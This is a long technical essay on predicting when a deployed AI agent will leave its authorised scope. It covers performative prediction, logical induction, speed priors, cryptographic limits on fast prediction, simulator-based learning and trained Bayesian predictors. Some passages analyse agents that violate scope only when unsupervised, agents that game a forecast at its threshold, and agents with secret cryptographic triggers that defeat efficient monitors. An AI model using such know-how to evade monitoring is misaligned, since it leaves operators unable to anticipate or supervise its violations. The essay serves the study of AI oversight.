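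The method works at a threshold because the forecaster can mix forecasts on either side of it. If the agent leaves its scope only when the forecast is 10% or less, the forecaster can give 10% in a tenth of episodes and 10.01% in the rest. Violations then occur in 10% of episodes, so any test that varies smoothly with the forecast finds almost no error. A test that separated the two forecasts would show that a violation always followed 10% and never followed 10.01%. Laplace's rule produced the same pattern in the supervision example and left the operator 90 units worse off than constant supervision would have.

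Perdomo proves that a perfectly calibrated forecast can have the worst possible accuracy. Suppose the operator responds to a high forecast by cutting the agent's permissions, so that the agent can finish fewer tasks within its scope. The probability of a violation is 10% if the forecast is 0 and rises 0.8 percentage points for each percentage point of the forecast. A constant forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated, because 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. But it explains none of the variation between episodes, and its expected squared error, (y − p)², is 0.25. A constant forecast of 0 would be slightly miscalibrated, but its error would be only 0.10, and the agent would leave its scope in 10% of episodes instead of 50%.

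### Retraining until the forecast fits

Developers commonly respond to changed data by retraining the model. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study retraining when the forecasts themselves cause the change. They call a model *performatively stable* if, on the data that results from deploying it, no other model has a lower loss. Retraining a stable model returns the same model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce.

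Retraining converges to a unique stable model under three conditions. The loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ (strong convexity), and its gradient must change at a rate of at most β as the model or the data change (smoothness). Third, when the parameters move by one unit, the distribution of the data may move by at most ε, with ε < γ/β. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For each condition, Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which it fails and retraining never converges. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives the same three conditions.

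For a single forecast probability and squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the probability of a violation must move by less than one point for each point of the forecast. The operator who cuts permissions meets this condition, because the probability moves by 0.8 points. Starting from 0, the forecast rises with retraining to 10%, 18%, 24.4% and so on, and is within a point of 50% after 18 rounds. Each round brings the forecast closer to the observed rate, but violations become more frequent and the squared error rises to its maximum.

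*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that once ε exceeds γ/(2β), the unique stable model can have the highest loss of all models, by an arbitrarily large margin, even though retraining still converges to it while ε is below γ/β. However, Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between stable and optimal models by a multiple of ε, so the two are nearly the same when the environment reacts weakly to predictions.

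The optimal forecast may also be inaccurate. Suppose a higher forecast makes the agent more careful, so that the probability of a violation is 25% minus half the forecast. The stable forecast of 16.7% is correct and has an expected squared error of 0.139. The optimal forecast is 25%, which is twice the resulting violation rate of 12.5%, but its expected error is only 0.125 because rarer violations make the outcomes easier to predict. A forecast of 50% would prevent every violation but have the largest error of the three. An operator therefore has to decide whether the forecaster should aim to report the risk accurately or to reduce it.

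A reaction with a threshold violates the third condition. If the agent leaves its scope exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, retraining on the latest data makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable forecast exists. Such jumps also occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. Graduation rates jump at that cut-off.

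Farina and Perdomo remove the conditions on the reaction by letting the forecaster choose at random among its past models. They use any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, even when an opponent picks each outcome after seeing the model. A uniform random choice among the T models it produces is stable up to regret/T. Finding a single stable model can be impossible, or as hard as problems with no known efficient algorithm.

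Retraining on the whole history instead of only the latest data is one such algorithm. With squared error, it forecasts the average of the outcomes logged so far, and its forecasts approach 1/2 against the threshold agent. The bound after 1,000 rounds is about 0.008. The result extends to several forecasters that influence the same population, and to reactions that depend on all earlier models.

Laplace's rule is almost the same procedure, so its forecasts in the supervision example are also nearly stable. No fixed probability would have had a noticeably lower squared error on that log. But the comparison class leaves out the rule "every tenth episode", which fits the log perfectly. The comparison also doesn't account for how the agent would have behaved under a different forecast.

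### A market that no fast trader can beat

The operator who has the agent's code but can't run it in time has a different kind of uncertainty. The code and the list of tasks determine whether the agent leaves its scope at episode 1,000, so the operator is uncertain about a logical consequence of what they already know. Standard probability theory doesn't cover this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable algorithm for assigning probabilities to logical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

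Logical induction treats each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 30%. Each day a slow process of deduction adds some proved statements, and traders place orders after seeing all prices up to and including that day's. A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why this produces good forecasts. If prices kept failing to reflect a pattern that a fast program can recognise, a trader could use that program to make money without limit.

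Garrabrant and colleagues construct the prices by listing all the possible traders and combining their orders into those of one large trader, which includes more traders each day. They then look for prices at which this large trader makes no trades. Such prices exist because each order must vary continuously with the prices, so no trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling.

This also explains how the market prices statements about its own prices. For each day n, there is a statement that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If these statements were repeatedly priced clearly below 50 cents, a trader could always win by buying them, and if they were repeatedly priced clearly above it, by selling them. The prices must therefore approach 50 cents. Once prices are close, a trader can't profit from which side of 50 cents they are on, because that would require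 switching abruptly between buying and selling at 50 cents.

The guarantee has no useful rate. A trader can make a large finite profit before the market learns a pattern, so the market can miss the pattern for a very long time, and no quantity comparable to K(μ) bounds the delay. Garrabrant and colleagues refer to "poor convergence bounds" and call the algorithm impractical. The guarantee also covers only what follows from the code, while a deployed agent's behaviour depends on tasks that the operator has not yet seen.

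Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors outperform Solomonoff's mixture in the limit. This does not contradict Putnam, because the result concerns the values that prices approach after unlimited time, and an operator needs the price before the episode begins. An agent that can compute that day's price can keep the forecast near 50% by leaving its scope exactly when the price of "the agent will leave its scope" is below 50 cents. The forecaster then loses about 1 bit per episode, the same as if it always forecast 50%.

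## Predictors limited to polynomial running time

A computable predictor can still be too slow to use. Solomonoff's mixture ignores running time, so a slow program has the same weight as a fast one of equal length. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a *speed prior*, a computable mixture that gives slow programs less weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved the first general bounds on the speed prior's errors and running time, and introduced a variant with a stronger guarantee.

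### Speed priors

Both versions build on a measure by Levin that adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so doubling the running time adds as much as one extra bit of length. In the variant, a program of |p| bits that prints the recorded log x in t steps contributes 2^(−|p|)/t to the probability of x. In Schmidhuber's prior, it contributes 2^(−2|p|)/t, up to a constant factor, so the length counts twice.

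Suppose a 30-bit program prints the 1,000-episode log in a million steps. It contributes about 2^(−50) to the variant, so the total log loss is at most 50 bits, compared with 30 for Solomonoff's mixture. If the running time grows with the square of the log's length, a log of a million episodes takes 10¹² steps, and the bound rises to 70 bits. Filan and colleagues prove for both priors that, on any deterministic log that some program generates in polynomial time, the number of wrong predictions grows at most logarithmically with the log's length.

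For random environments, Filan and colleagues have a useful bound only for the variant. The programs in these mixtures read their random bits from the same tape as their code, so a program that prints a particular random log has to include the random bits that produced it. Under the variant, the total KL divergence over n episodes is still only of order log n, provided that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the environment's probabilities to within a constant factor. The expected number of wrong predictions then exceeds the informed forecaster's by at most order √(n log n). Schmidhuber's prior counts the random bits twice, so the same proof gives only a useless bound that can grow in proportion to n. Filan and colleagues suspect that the better bound is false for his prior.

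Neither prior is practical to compute. The algorithm for Schmidhuber's prior takes roughly 2^(2n) steps in the worst case on a log of n episodes, or about 10⁶⁰⁰ steps for 1,000 episodes. The variant's algorithm takes doubly exponential time, which means the exponent itself grows exponentially. No polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate either prior on every log, because Putnam's procedure would then take only polynomial time to generate a log that violates the error bounds.

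Schmidhuber's prior is computable in polynomial time on logs generated by a polynomial-time program p. But the number of steps includes a factor of 2^(2|p|), because the algorithm searches all programs up to a certain length. This factor is about 10¹⁸ for a 30-bit program and 10⁶⁰⁰ for a 1,000-bit one. A predictor that Vovk described in 1989 runs in polynomial time on every log, but its designer must first fix a polynomial limit on the environment's running time and a logarithmic limit on how many bits of its program the environment uses. At n = 1,000 episodes, a limit of log₂ n allows about 10 bits, and so only about 1,000 programs.

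### Logs that look random to every fast predictor

Cryptography relies on one-way functions, which gives a strong reason to think that no cleverer method can avoid the search in general. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) lists candidates based on factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems. Nobody has proved that any of them is one-way, and a quantum computer could break many of those based on factoring or discrete logarithms. Any one-way function can be used to build a *pseudorandom generator*, a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no polynomial-time test can tell from coin flips.

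Suppose an agent contains such a generator with a secret 256-bit seed. In each episode it draws four bits and leaves its scope if all four are 1, which happens in about 1/16 of episodes. If the generator and the rule take 1,000 bits of code, K(μ) is about 1,256 bits, and the ideal predictor loses at most that much over a million episodes. A polynomial-time predictor can do hardly any better than forecasting 1/16 every time, which loses about 337,000 bits in total. The variant speed prior has almost the same bound as the ideal predictor because the generator is fast, but nobody can compute its forecasts in time.

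The constant forecast is well calibrated and stays below the operator's 10% threshold, so the operator never supervises. The million episodes contain about 62,500 violations, so the operator loses about 62,500 units. An operator who knew the seed would supervise exactly those episodes and lose about 6,250 units.

In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Levin showed that a general prediction method, *universal extrapolation*, is infeasible if and only if one-way functions exist. Universal extrapolation takes the start of a sequence from any polynomial-time random program and draws a continuation with the right probabilities. Liu and Pass proved a related equivalence about Kᵗ, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within t steps. They showed that one-way functions exist if and only if every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on a noticeable share of strings.

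Half of Liu and Pass's proof uses a function that takes a length and a program of that length, runs the program for t steps and returns the length together with the output. Anyone who could invert this function could find the shortest fast program for a string by trying each length in turn. The other half relies on the fact that a pseudorandom string has a short, fast program (the generator plus its seed), while a truly random one almost never does. An algorithm that computed Kᵗ for every string could therefore tell the two apart. An algorithm that is right on most strings might still fail on the rare pseudorandom ones, so Liu and Pass construct a generator whose outputs are spread widely enough to prevent this.

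The limit applies even to modest goals. Goldberg and colleagues show that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can predict the outputs of arbitrary small circuits slightly better than chance, even on average over the circuits and their inputs. They consider this compatible with the success of machine learning, because practical methods exploit regularities in natural data and have no guarantee that covers all circuits. An agent's ordinary mistakes probably don't depend on a cryptographic computation, so they may well be predictable. But a developer or an attacker could give an agent a secret trigger that does depend on one, and an efficient predictor then couldn't anticipate the violations, however much logged behaviour it had.

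### Extrapolation if complexity is easy to estimate

In 2026 Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima proved a positive result under the opposite assumption, that a fast randomised algorithm can estimate the complexity of every string x. With probability at least 2/3, the estimate must lie between K(x) and Kᵗ(x) plus a term of order log |x|, where |x| is the length of x. Goldberg and colleagues, including Nanashima, present the result in their survey.

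Under this assumption, a single efficient algorithm can extrapolate every sequence that a randomised program of s bits generates within t steps. Its probabilities at a random position are within ε of the true ones with probability at least 1−δ, as in the survey's definition of a good forecaster. It runs in time polynomial in s, t, 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of observations and the number n of bits in each.

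If one-way functions exist, the assumption is false and the theorem gives no guarantee. It still shows that solving one task, estimating complexity, would be enough to predict efficiently in every environment with a short, fast program. The proof also shows why fast prediction is harder than ideal prediction even without secret seeds.

The main difficulty is *computational depth*, roughly the number of bits by which a log's shortest fast description exceeds its shortest description of any kind. Logs of zeros and logs of coin flips both have almost no depth, because their two descriptions are about equally long, short for zeros and long for coin flips. Suppose that an agent's code contains a table of 1,000 zeros and ones, and that the agent follows the table repeatedly from start to finish. A 100-bit program could compute the table, but would take astronomically long to run. After one pass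 through the table, the log's fast description needs about 1,000 bits and its shortest one about 100, so its depth is about 900. The earlier methods for drawing continuations take time exponential in the depth, here about 2⁹⁰⁰ steps.

The second pass should be easy to predict, since a fast predictor only needs to copy the first. Hirahara and Nanashima use this by cutting the sequence into long blocks and dividing the past into *advice* and *context*. The completed blocks are advice, which every candidate program can read without generating them. The observations so far in the current block are context, and a program counts only if its output begins with them. With the first pass through the table as advice, the second has a very short, fast description, so its depth falls almost to zero.

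In general, if each block's depth is measured given the blocks before it, the depths add up to at most a multiple of s plus a multiple of log t for each block. If there are enough blocks, most of them therefore have a depth of order log t, and a search that takes time exponential in log t takes time polynomial in t.

Using the whole past as advice would not work, because a program can read the past and still continue it incorrectly. Even with the advice, the forecaster incurs an extra loss of order log t bits in each block, so each block must contain many observations to keep the average extra loss small. If ε and δ are both 0.1 and t is a million, each block needs about 20,000 observations, ignoring constants. A 1,000-bit program requires about 50 blocks, or a million observations in total.

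That is the same order as in the classical bound for Solomonoff's predictor, which requires about s/(ε²δ) observations. But this simple version of the method takes time t^(O(1/δ)), so at δ = 0.1 the exponent is a constant times 10. The full theorem avoids the growing exponent but needs far more data, about n²s/(ε⁶δ⁵) observations. For the same s, ε and δ, this is 10¹⁴ times n², again ignoring constants and logarithms. At one single-bit observation per second, a million observations take 12 days and 10¹⁴ take about three million years. The survey leaves open whether an efficient method can work with the classical number of observations.

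Irregular change makes both requirements harder to meet. If specifying the date of a change adds 20 bits to s, the classical requirement rises by about 20,000 observations and the full theorem's requirement by 2 × 10¹² times n². When an agent changes more often than once in 20,000 episodes, even the classical requirement grows faster than the log. Describing the changes as random keeps s small, but the guarantee then doesn't cover when they occur, as with the ideal predictor.

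### Learning with a simulator

All these methods try to predict the whole log. An operator who sees each task before the agent starts needs to predict only whether the agent will leave its scope on that task. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies this easier problem. An arbitrary process generates T inputs, each of which may depend on all earlier ones. After seeing each input, the learner predicts its label, 0 or 1, and is then shown the correct label. Regret here is the number of wrong predictions the learner makes minus the number made by the best rule in a given class.

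One measure of a class of prediction rules is its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Suppose an agent that makes payments leaves its scope whenever a payment exceeds some fixed sum. A threshold rule labels payments above its threshold 1 and all others 0. The class of all such rules has VC dimension 1, because any single payment can receive either label, but no rule labels a smaller payment 1 and a larger one 0. When inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

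With arbitrary inputs, even thresholds cannot be learned. An adversary can always choose a payment midway between the largest payment labeled 0 so far and the smallest labeled 1. Past labels then give no information about the next one, and the learner can be wrong half the time indefinitely.

Voitovych and colleagues restore learnability by giving the learner a simulator, a program that generates artificial sequences of inputs with approximately the right distribution. The operator might use a language model that writes realistic task lists. Let d be the VC dimension, N the number of simulated sequences and KL the divergence from the real process to the simulator. If the true labelling rule belongs to the class, the expected regret is, up to a constant factor, at most

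d log T + dT/N + d·KL + T·KL/log(1 + N/T).

With a perfect simulator, the KL divergence is zero, and the bound for threshold rules, 1,000 episodes and a million simulated sequences is about 10 errors, however strongly the tasks depend on one another. With a divergence of 2 bits, the bound is about 210 errors, and almost all of that comes from the final term. More simulation barely reduces this term because N is inside a logarithm. Reducing it from 200 to 20 would take about 10³³ simulated sequences, and Voitovych and colleagues prove that the trade-off is essentially unavoidable. KL divergence is still a convenient measure of the simulator's quality, since developers usually train language models to minimise log loss.

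Voitovych and colleagues prove that if the true rule may lie outside the class, regret can grow in proportion to T even when the predictor has complete sequences from a perfect simulator and the class has VC dimension 1. This result does not depend on computing time.

A *conditional* simulator, which can continue any given sequence of inputs, removes the obstacle. The regret is then at most of order √(dT(1 + KL)) for any fixed labelling rule, or about 55 in the example with a divergence of 2 bits. The learner also runs in polynomial time if it has a subroutine for finding the rule in the class that best fits a set of labelled examples.

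That subroutine can require solving the cryptographic problem. An agent with a secret 256-bit seed has 2²⁵⁶ possible rules, so their VC dimension is at most 256 and the regret bound is modest. But finding a rule that fits the log amounts to finding the seed.

An operator without a simulator can use a universal one, which picks a random program and runs it for a limited time. Voitovych and colleagues use this to construct one algorithm that learns any class of finite VC dimension for every process that generates its inputs within a given polynomial time. The algorithm's average regret per episode tends to zero, and its running time is polynomial in T^d. Drawing complete sequences from the universal simulator is easy, but continuing a given sequence is a form of universal extrapolation and therefore infeasible if one-way functions exist. The learner avoids this extrapolation by never predicting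 the inputs.

The universal guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. The divergence from a process to the universal simulator can be about as large as the length of the shortest fast program for the process. With T² simulated sequences and a 1,000-bit program, the final term of the bound is about 1,000·T/log₂ T, which is smaller than T only once T exceeds 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A simulator built for a particular kind of process can do much better. For example, Voitovych and colleagues obtain an efficient conditional simulator for systems in which each state is a linear function of the previous one plus random noise, even when the function is unknown.

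### When an agent follows a fixed rule

All these regret bounds assume that the label is a function of the input, fixed before the process generates any inputs. Voitovych and colleagues justify this by treating the correct labelling as a fixed property of the world, although they note that some of their results hold under milder conditions. For an AI agent, the labels record its behaviour, so the assumption is about how the agent works.

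An agent with fixed weights, no memory between episodes and no randomness in its output satisfies the assumption if the input contains everything the agent sees. But many deployed language models choose their words partly at random, so the same task can lead to a violation one time and not another. Adding the random numbers to the input would make the outcome a fixed function of the input again, but the operator doesn't have them before the episode.

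A software update also changes the label for a given task. If the input includes the episode number, "stay within scope up to episode 500 and leave it afterwards" is a single fixed rule. The class must then contain rules that switch at unknown episodes, and allowing up to k switches gives it a VC dimension of k + 1. With a perfect simulator, the bound for 1,000 episodes is about 20 errors for one switch. For 99 switches it is about 1,000 errors, or roughly one per episode, so it guarantees nothing.

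Memory causes no difficulty if it contains only earlier tasks, because the input can include them. But an agent that leaves its scope only when unsupervised, as in the earlier example, reacts to the forecast indirectly, because the operator uses the forecast to decide whether to supervise it. Adding "supervised" or "unsupervised" to the input makes the agent's behaviour a fixed rule again, but the inputs then depend on the forecasts, and the theorems require the process to generate all the inputs before the first prediction. A harmless agent can also violate the assumption if its developer retrains it whenever the forecast risk is high.

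The assumption is easiest to satisfy when nobody acts on the forecasts. An operator could run a frozen copy of the agent on a fixed list of tasks, supervise every episode and let the learner predict in the background. The learner then finds a rule about a supervised agent, and the regret bound does not cover episodes in which the operator stops supervising because the forecast is low.

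## Neural networks trained to approximate a Bayesian mixture

A developer can train a neural network to learn a mixture's forecasts from the logs of a great many simulated agents, instead of calculating the forecasts directly. The trained network then makes each forecast with a single computation of fixed size. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, call this an amortised Bayesian predictor, because most of the computation happens once, during training.

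### Why log loss leads to the mixture

Training repeats a simple cycle. The developer draws an environment from a prior, draws a log from that environment, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its log loss on the log. The input never includes the identity of the environment. Taken together, the logs are therefore draws from the mixture ξ of all the environments, and the network's average total log loss is

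entropy of ξ + KL divergence from ξ to the network.

The entropy is the mixture's own average loss, which training cannot reduce. The divergence is zero only if the network's forecasts equal the mixture's. Minimising log loss therefore moves the network towards the mixture, although no training step calculates a posterior.

Suppose the careful agents from the earlier two-candidate example supply 7/8 of the training logs and the careless ones 1/8. A perfectly trained network then makes the same forecasts as the mixture in that example, 8.6% for the first episode and 13% for the second if the first code is a 1. The network's parameters stay fixed between the two forecasts, and only the log in its input changes. Researchers call this way of adapting to the input in-context learning.

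The divergence in the formula is the approximation gap η. It vanishes if the network can represent the mixture and training finds the right parameters. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (*Learning Universal Predictors*, 2024) call these assumptions unrealistic and remark that convergence follows from them tautologically. Experiments are needed to determine how small the gap gets in practice.

### Comparison with exact predictors

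For some classes of environments, a fast algorithm computes the exact mixture, so researchers can measure how far a trained network's predictions are from it. Genewein and colleagues review several such tests. In the simplest test, LSTMs (networks that read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward) learned to predict flips of coins with unknown bias. Their predictions matched those of the exact mixture, and their internal states corresponded to the counts of heads and tails that a Bayesian predictor would keep.

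Grau-Moya and colleagues used a harder class of environments, in which the probability of the next code depends on the last few codes, and how many of them matter depends on what they are. For example, an agent might leave its scope with probability 1/4 straight after a violation and 1/16 after two clean episodes. The context tree weighting algorithm computes the mixture over all such environments. The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers (the architecture behind most language models) in three sizes on logs of 256 codes. On 6,000 new logs, the largest networks of both types matched the exact algorithm's average loss. On data with hidden switches between regimes, other networks' loss over a whole log came within about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) of the exact predictor's.

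On logs of 1,024 codes, four times the training length, the exact algorithm worked as well as before, but the LSTMs gradually deteriorated and the Transformers failed badly. Genewein and colleagues suspect the cause was the Transformers' positional encodings, which mark each item's place in the input. Places beyond 256 never occurred in training. Matching the exact mixture over the first 256 episodes would therefore give an operator no reason to trust such a Transformer's forecast for episode 1,000.

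Nobody can compute the exact mixture for a large language model, but researchers can test the model for properties that every Bayesian predictor must have. If the order of a log's entries carries no information, the current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts the predictor expects to make after the next entry. Genewein and colleagues cite tests by Falck and others that found systematic violations of this rule in leading language models. The violations show that the models were some distance from the optimum of training. They don't refute the theory, because it predicts Bayesian behaviour only at that optimum.

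### Random programs as training data

In their 2024 experiments, Grau-Moya and colleagues also went beyond classes with a known solution by training networks on the outputs of random programs, each run for a limited number of steps. If coin flips determine the programs' bits, the outputs follow a truncated version of Solomonoff's mixture. As the limits on program length, running time and output length grow, the truncated mixture approaches the full one.

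Most random programs print nothing of interest. Drawing each symbol of a program with probabilities that depend on the two symbols before it raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the mixture remains universal under such changes to the sampling probabilities if every beginning of a program keeps a positive probability and the probability of a beginning tends to zero as it gets longer. The altered mixture is Solomonoff's mixture for a different reference machine.

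Larger networks predicted the program outputs better. Large Transformers also transferred what they had learned to other tasks, including binary modular arithmetic, reversing a string, and the logs with variable memory. These results are encouraging, but they don't measure η for the universal mixture, because there is no exact predictor to compare with. The sample is also small relative to the class. Among a billion training logs, an environment with prior weight 2^(−20) appears about 950 times, while one with weight 2^(−40) has less than a 0.1% chance of appearing. Forecasts for the rarer environment depend entirely on how the network generalises, which can't be determined from the log-loss argument.

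Genewein and colleagues regard ordinary language-model training as a version of the same method, with text, code and mathematics in place of random programs. As evidence, they report how well models compress kinds of data they were not trained on. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022 trained on text, compressed images to 48% of their original size, compared with 62% for the specialised image format PNG, and audio to 21%, compared with 30% for the specialised audio format FLAC. A Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, also trained on text, more than doubled the size of both. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, likewise found that small models could handle several kinds of data if trained on them, but generally transferred poorly to new kinds.

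*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a low log loss doesn't establish that a network weights each program by 2^(−length), because a network can also compress well by learning statistical regularities. The objection seems right on this point. Transfer to images shows that the model's implicit prior is broad, but an error bound requires the prior weight of the particular environment, which can't be determined from a compression score.

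A network also has a fixed amount of computation for each forecast, and chess illustrates how much it can do within that limit. Genewein and colleagues describe Transformers trained on positions from 10 million games, with each position annotated by a strong chess engine. Without searching through future moves, a network with 9 million parameters solved 89% of a set of puzzles, and one with 270 million solved 95%. The engine, which does search, solved practically all of them. A network may similarly fail to predict some of the behaviour of an agent that relies on a long computation.

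### A small average gap and a large local error

Genewein and colleagues describe a trained network's loss in a single environment μ as the sum of the entropy of μ, the KL divergence from μ to the ideal mixture, and the approximation gap. This sum is correct on average over environments drawn from the prior, but it can be far too low for a single environment. The gap is an average over logs drawn from the whole mixture, and the network's extra loss may be concentrated on a few of them.

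Li and Teng work out how much this matters. Suppose that η is 0.01 bits and that μ has prior weight w = 2^(−20), about one in a million. The ideal mixture's cumulative squared error in μ is at most 14. For the trained predictor, the guarantee is

cumulative squared error ≤ ln 2 · (√(log₂(1/w)) + √(η/w))²,

which is of order log(1/w) + η/w. Here η/w is about 10,500 and the bound about 7,900. A forecast of a binary code has a squared error of at most 2, so no predictor can accumulate more than 2,000 over 1,000 episodes. The guarantee therefore promises nothing.

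The term η/w arises because only one training log in a million comes from μ. An extra loss of 10,500 bits on those logs therefore adds only 0.01 bits to the average over all logs.

Averaged over the training prior, the same network predicts almost as well as the mixture. At each step, the mixture's forecast is the weighted mean of the candidates' forecasts. The candidates' mean squared distance from any other forecast is their variance around that mean plus the squared distance between the mean and the other forecast. Li and Teng sum this over all steps and find that replacing the mixture with the network raises the average error by exactly the squared error between the two. That increase is at most (ln 2)η, or less than 0.007 in the example. Averaging the single-environment bounds would not give this result, because each of the infinitely many environments contributes w · η/w = η, so the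 sum is infinite.

The average excess is at most η when error is measured by KL divergence, but it can be of order √η under the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities.

### How a rare beginning can hide the error

Li and Teng show that the large single-environment bound is tight up to a constant factor by constructing a predictor that predicts badly where errors barely increase the training loss. They take an environment that always produces one particular log, and a beginning of that log with small probability q under the mixture. The predictor copies the mixture everywhere except after this beginning, where it forecasts 1/2 for the next N codes.

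Each altered forecast adds at most 1 bit of divergence in the logs where it occurs, and those logs have a total probability of at most q. Altering N forecasts therefore adds at most qN bits to the gap, so N can be as large as η/q. In the chosen environment, however, the rare beginning always occurs, so each of the N forecasts has a squared error of 1/2, for a total of about η/(2q). If q is close to the environment's prior weight w, this total is of order η/w. For Solomonoff's mixture, Li and Teng use a counting argument to show that infinitely many environments have such beginnings. For every m, some log consisting of a marker of m + 1 codes, m irregular codes and then zeros has a beginning that no program of fewer than m bits can print.

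The network's forecasts can be worse than always forecasting 1/2. Suppose an agent's first 20 episodes show an irregular pattern of violations that occurs in only one training log in a million, and the agent then violates its scope in each of the other 980 episodes. After the first 20, the ideal mixture is almost certain of further violations. A network that instead forecasts a 0.1% chance of a violation in each remaining episode has a total squared error of nearly 2,000, the maximum. An operator who relied on it would leave the agent unsupervised through all 980 violations. But each forecast adds at most about 10 bits of divergence, and only in one log in a million, so together they add less than 0.01 bits to the gap.

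The construction proves that such a failure is possible when the gap is small, but not that ordinary training produces one, since Li and Teng alter the forecasts by hand for a chosen environment. A network that has learned a general rule about violations may well apply it after an unfamiliar beginning too. But failing to do so would barely raise the training loss, and Li and Teng cite studies in which small networks trained to imitate larger ones improved on average while getting worse on under-represented groups. Someone could also plant such a weakness on purpose with almost no effect on the average loss.

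Li and Teng state that they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs and that they checked and revised them.

### When deployment differs from training

Between the average over the training prior and a single environment lies the usual case, in which an operator faces a different mix of agents from the one used in training. Suppose no environment is more than C times as common in deployment as in training. Li and Teng compare the network with the ideal mixture for the deployed agents, and bound its average excess error by

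ln 2 · (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

With η at 0.01 bits, the bound is about 3 for C = 10, 28 for C = 1,000 and 7,900 for C = 2^20. If an environment the operator faces had no weight in training, no finite C exists and the theorem doesn't apply.

This gives developers a reason to add more logs of the agents they care about. Suppose agents that change their behaviour after a software update make up one-millionth of the training logs. If the developer raises their share to 1%, C falls to 100 and the average excess bound for these agents falls to about 9. About half of that would remain even for a perfect network, because the predictor must still infer from the log which kind of agent it is predicting. For the other agents, which now make up 99% of the training logs, the bound rises only from 0.007 to 0.03. The same calculation applies to fine-tuning, when a developer trains an existing network on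 new data mixed with some of the old data to prevent forgetting. If the new and old data have equal shares, both bounds are about 0.9.

These figures assume that the network also reaches a gap of 0.01 bits on the new mixture, and they are averages over the family. If the 1% is divided equally among 1,000 kinds of changing agent, each kind has a weight of 1 in 100,000, and the bound on the total error for any single kind is about 880. The extra logs therefore protect the operator only if the developer knows roughly what kind of change to expect.

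The theorem also affects the choice of language for random training programs. Suppose the length of each environment's shortest program differs by at most 10 bits between two reference machines. Changing the machine then adds at most about 10 bits to the ideal predictor's bound. For the trained predictor, however, C can be as large as 4^10, or 2^20, which again gives an average excess bound of 7,900. This makes Grau-Moya and colleagues' result that a modified program distribution stays universal less reassuring for a network with a gap than for the ideal predictor.

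Li and Teng suggest two changes to the training objective. One is to minimise the loss in the worst category instead of the average loss, if the developer can label the training logs by category. The gap within a category then limits the average error there without being divided by the category's share. With 100 categories, an equally weighted mixture keeps each gap to at most 6.6 bits.

The other proposal is to minimise the average of a higher power of the log loss, so that rare large losses count for more. Squaring the loss changes the term η/w to √(η/w), where η is now the excess in the squared loss. At the values in the example, the term falls from 10,500 to about 100, ignoring constants. This method requires no labels, but it adds a term to the bound that grows logarithmically with the length of the log. Li and Teng report no experiments with either method.

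### What training data can establish

All these bounds take η as given, but a developer can't determine it from the training loss alone, because the measured loss is the entropy of the mixture plus η. For artificial data with an exact predictor, the developer can compute the entropy and subtract it from the loss. The entropy of human text is unknown because nobody can write down the prior from which the text comes. If another network reaches a loss 5 bits lower on the same distribution, the first network's η is at least 5 bits, but such comparisons can't give an upper limit.

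The value of 0.01 bits is also optimistic because η covers a whole log, and a shortfall of 0.01 bits per episode adds up to 10 bits over 1,000 episodes. The average excess bound under the training prior is then about 7, and the bound for the family with 1% of the training rises from 9 to about 810.

Training on finite data adds another source of error. Li and Teng consider a network trained on m independent logs. Part of the gap between the network and the mixture remains because the architecture cannot represent the mixture exactly, and part because the optimisation is imperfect. The probability that the gap exceeds the sum of these two parts by any fixed margin falls exponentially as m grows, but the expected gap can still be infinite. This happens, for example, when each log is a single fair coin flip and training chooses between "always 0" and "1 with probability 1/4". With probability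 2^(−m), every training flip is 0 and training selects "always 0", which incurs an infinite loss at the first 1.

Squared error avoids this problem because it has a maximum. The expected average excess error is at most the sum of the two remaining gaps plus a term that also shrinks exponentially with m. But the theorem doesn't give a usable estimate of how much data this takes, because the rate of decline in the proof is at most about the square of the probability of the rarest possible log. If all 2^1000 binary logs of 1,000 episodes can occur, the rarest has a probability of at most 2^(−1000), and the term is too large to give a useful bound until the developer has more than 10^600 training logs.

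An ideal learner would need much less data. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* describes an uncomputable predictor that learns from a dataset of sequences as well as the sequence it is predicting. Its total excess loss over the dataset is at most the complexity of the process that generated the data. If that complexity is a million bits, the average excess loss over 100 million logs is at most 0.01 bits per log. The difference between this requirement and 10^600 reflects how little can be proved about networks as developers train them.

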